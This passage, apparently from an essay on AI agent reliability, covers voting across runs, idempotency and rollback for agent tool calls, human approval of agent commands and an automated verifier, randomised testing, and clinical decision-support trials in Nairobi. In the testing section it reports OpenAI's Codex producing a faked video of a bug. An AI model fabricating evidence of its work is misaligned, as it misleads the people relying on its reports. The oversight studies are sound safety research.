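at three times the cost. But if the agent always makes the same mistake on the same 10% of tasks, all three runs share it and the majority is still right only 90% of the time. If half of its failures are of this kind and the rest are random, voting raises the rate to 94%. METR's repeated runs of a task mostly ended the same way, so a small gain is probably more typical than a large one. Voting can even do harm. On a task that the agent gets right 40% of the time, with its wrong answers all agreeing, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

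Voting across several runs also requires answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers, because each run will word an email differently. The product has to take the vote before it acts, because if three runs each issue a refund, the customer is refunded three times.

### A million steps without an error

Voting worked extremely well in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Cognizant. The study used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that makes one error in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of completing them all correctly.

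Their system used a fresh model call for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, which went into the next prompt, so no call had to deal with a long history. For each move, the system collected answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with probability

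$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

If the model makes one error in 1,000 answers, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing the whole puzzle without a mistake. Requiring a lead of three raises that to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes. The system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, with a lead of three and more than three million calls.

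The errors weren't entirely independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. To reduce shared errors, the system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers above roughly 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When software repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves. A product that silently corrects formatting errors can therefore lose a useful warning that an answer may be wrong.

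The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Each move has one right answer that depends only on the position and the previous move, so software can count identical answers as votes. Each call also produces only one move. If it had to produce many, two answers would rarely match exactly, and the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. Meyerson and colleagues also knew the correct moves, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose *k* before paying for the full run.

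Most office work has none of these advantages. Two good replies to a complaint can differ in every sentence, and someone first has to work out how to split the task into steps. In the puzzle, the prompt supplied the strategy, and if that strategy had been wrong, voting would have selected wrong moves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle. They tested whether a model can carry out a long plan and, apart from promising early tests on multiplying large numbers, left planning itself to future work.

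### Retries and rollback

A wrong vote in the puzzle did no harm, because the system discarded it before moving a disk. An agent that calls outside services can't always discard an error before it takes effect. Suppose it asks a bank to make a payment and gets no reply. If the bank paid but its reply got lost, the agent may pay twice by trying again. If the request never arrived and the agent doesn't try again, the payment won't be made.

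Conventional software solves this with an idempotency key, a label that stays the same each time the program resends a request. When the bank receives the same key again, it returns the first result instead of making another payment. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes an interface for company software that requires a key for every action that changes data and stores the key for 24 hours by default.

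Agents can defeat this protection because the model writes the request again on each attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval. If the first request has the note "refund for order 1234" and the second has "order 1234 refund", the keys will differ and the customer may get two refunds. Leaving the note out of the calculation could make the service ignore a second payment the customer wanted. It is safer for the harness to create the key once, save it, and reuse it until that step is finished.

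Rollback has a similar problem. The harness can restore the agent's state from a checkpoint after a failure, but this doesn't reverse payments the agent has made since the checkpoint. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), a restored agent repeats a transfer with a new reference number, so the bank accepts it as a new transaction. None of the 12 agent frameworks that *ACRFence* surveys guarantees that an action happens exactly once.

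An agent that might crash during a task needs a lasting record of which actions took effect. Changing the order of the steps doesn't help, as *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains. If the agent pays first and then saves its progress, a crash in between can lead to a second payment. If it records the payment first, a crash before paying can mean that the payment never happens.

An agent can also check whether the first attempt worked before trying again. But *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) found that a check that misses requests still in progress was worse than no check, because agents trusted it when they should have asked a person. The most effective remedy it measured was a tool that makes repeated requests harmless, which helped more than a better model. In the existing tools, however, only two of the 11 operations that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key that identifies repeated requests.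 Some harnesses also retry failed calls without telling the model, so if the operation is unsafe to repeat, each lost reply causes a duplicate operation.

When software can't undo an action, it can sometimes compensate for it, for example by refunding a payment. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) traces this idea to sagas, an older method that splits long transactions into steps, each with a compensating action. A refund can correct a duplicate charge, but no action can reverse the disclosure of a confidential message. Agent research has paid little attention to either undoing actions or compensating for them. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed, only 27 offered any rollback. Restoring an agent's own state is often not enough. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have sufficed in only 35 of their 95 failed runs.

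### How well people review

Product teams often require a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse. Claude Code used to require approval for individual commands by default, and users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that people were careless.

To test users' attention to approval requests, Anthropic had a research company give coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's verifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

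Anthropic sells Claude Code and used this study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, with nothing of their own at risk. Developers protecting their own database may well be more careful, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss more than half. In the earlier example, a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of the 80 rejected errors would leave 89 errors per 1,000 outputs, only 11 fewer than the original 100. A reviewer who receives only suspicious cases should do better, which is a good reason to send fewer.

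Frequent approval requests also encourage people to turn the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval altogether. Users examine larger decisions more closely, and they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of these rejections may reflect taste, but a user knows better than any verifier whether a plan is what they wanted. Asking users to approve the plan therefore makes better use of their attention than asking about every command.

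### Testing in place of review

Some practitioners would drop most human review of code. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu argues for randomised testing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and checks whether any makes the software misbehave. Luu spent a decade at the chip designer Centaur, where about 1,000 machines ran such tests around the clock for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. The company didn't review code by default and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Agents can now write more code than people can read, and Luu expects this kind of testing to keep up.

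Testing takes a lot of effort, roughly 55% of the total at Centaur. Models also write poor tests unless someone directs them, and Luu found that the random test generators they write miss basic cases. OpenAI's Codex once produced a convincing video of a bug appearing after a particular code change. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that the video was a fake made in an artificial browser environment. Having several independent agents check each reported bug substantially reduced false alarms but used more tokens.

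Centaur is one company, and its dedicated test engineers may have mattered as much as its methods. Randomised testing also needs a rule for recognising a wrong result, such as a processor's specification, and there is no equivalent for a good answer to a complaint. Luu replies that the method has worked on every kind of software that people said would be an exception. This is a fair answer for code, but it doesn't cover tools that produce advice or correspondence.

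In practice, the two camps differ less than they seem to, because both keep some human review. At Luu's current employer, people still review the fixes that agents write in response to support tickets. Anthropic, despite its results on inattentive reviewers, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode's verifier would have missed about one in nine of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, which is too many when one of them could delete a company's data.

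### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, a language model checks clinicians' work. The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge, but the clinician makes every decision.

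*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied about 39,600 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Physicians who didn't know about the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits.

Much of Penda's work went into the timing and number of warnings. An earlier version gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. For the new version, Penda tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change. Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes a section of the record. It also made red alerts for incomplete medical histories less frequent so that clinicians wouldn't start ignoring them. It later added the green tick because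 clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning would appear. After the launch, responses slowed when many clinicians used the tool at once, and engineers brought the average response time below three seconds.

At first, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in the control group, where the tool ran without showing its warnings. Penda then had colleagues coach them and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers. Their rate fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at 40%. The table shows how many fewer errors clinicians with the tool made than those without it.

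| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

This is good evidence that how a company introduces a tool affects whether people act on its warnings. The evidence that it also affects errors is weaker. The first month's reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could be due to chance. The later reductions are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the margins of error for the two periods overlap. Coaching, faster responses and practice came at nearly the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. Even in the later period, the published figures imply treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. The physicians judged only the written records, so better notes could have looked like better care. OpenAI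 funded the study and helped analyse it.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial at Penda from April to July 2025 to test whether patients did better when their clinician had the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main analysis included 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was also compatible with no benefit. Experts gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool.

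The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. This trial added no incentives to use the tool, and the experts judged clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. At four cents per patient, even a small benefit could be worth the cost of running the model. One of the researchers estimates that detecting such a benefit would take a trial of about 139,000 people, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.
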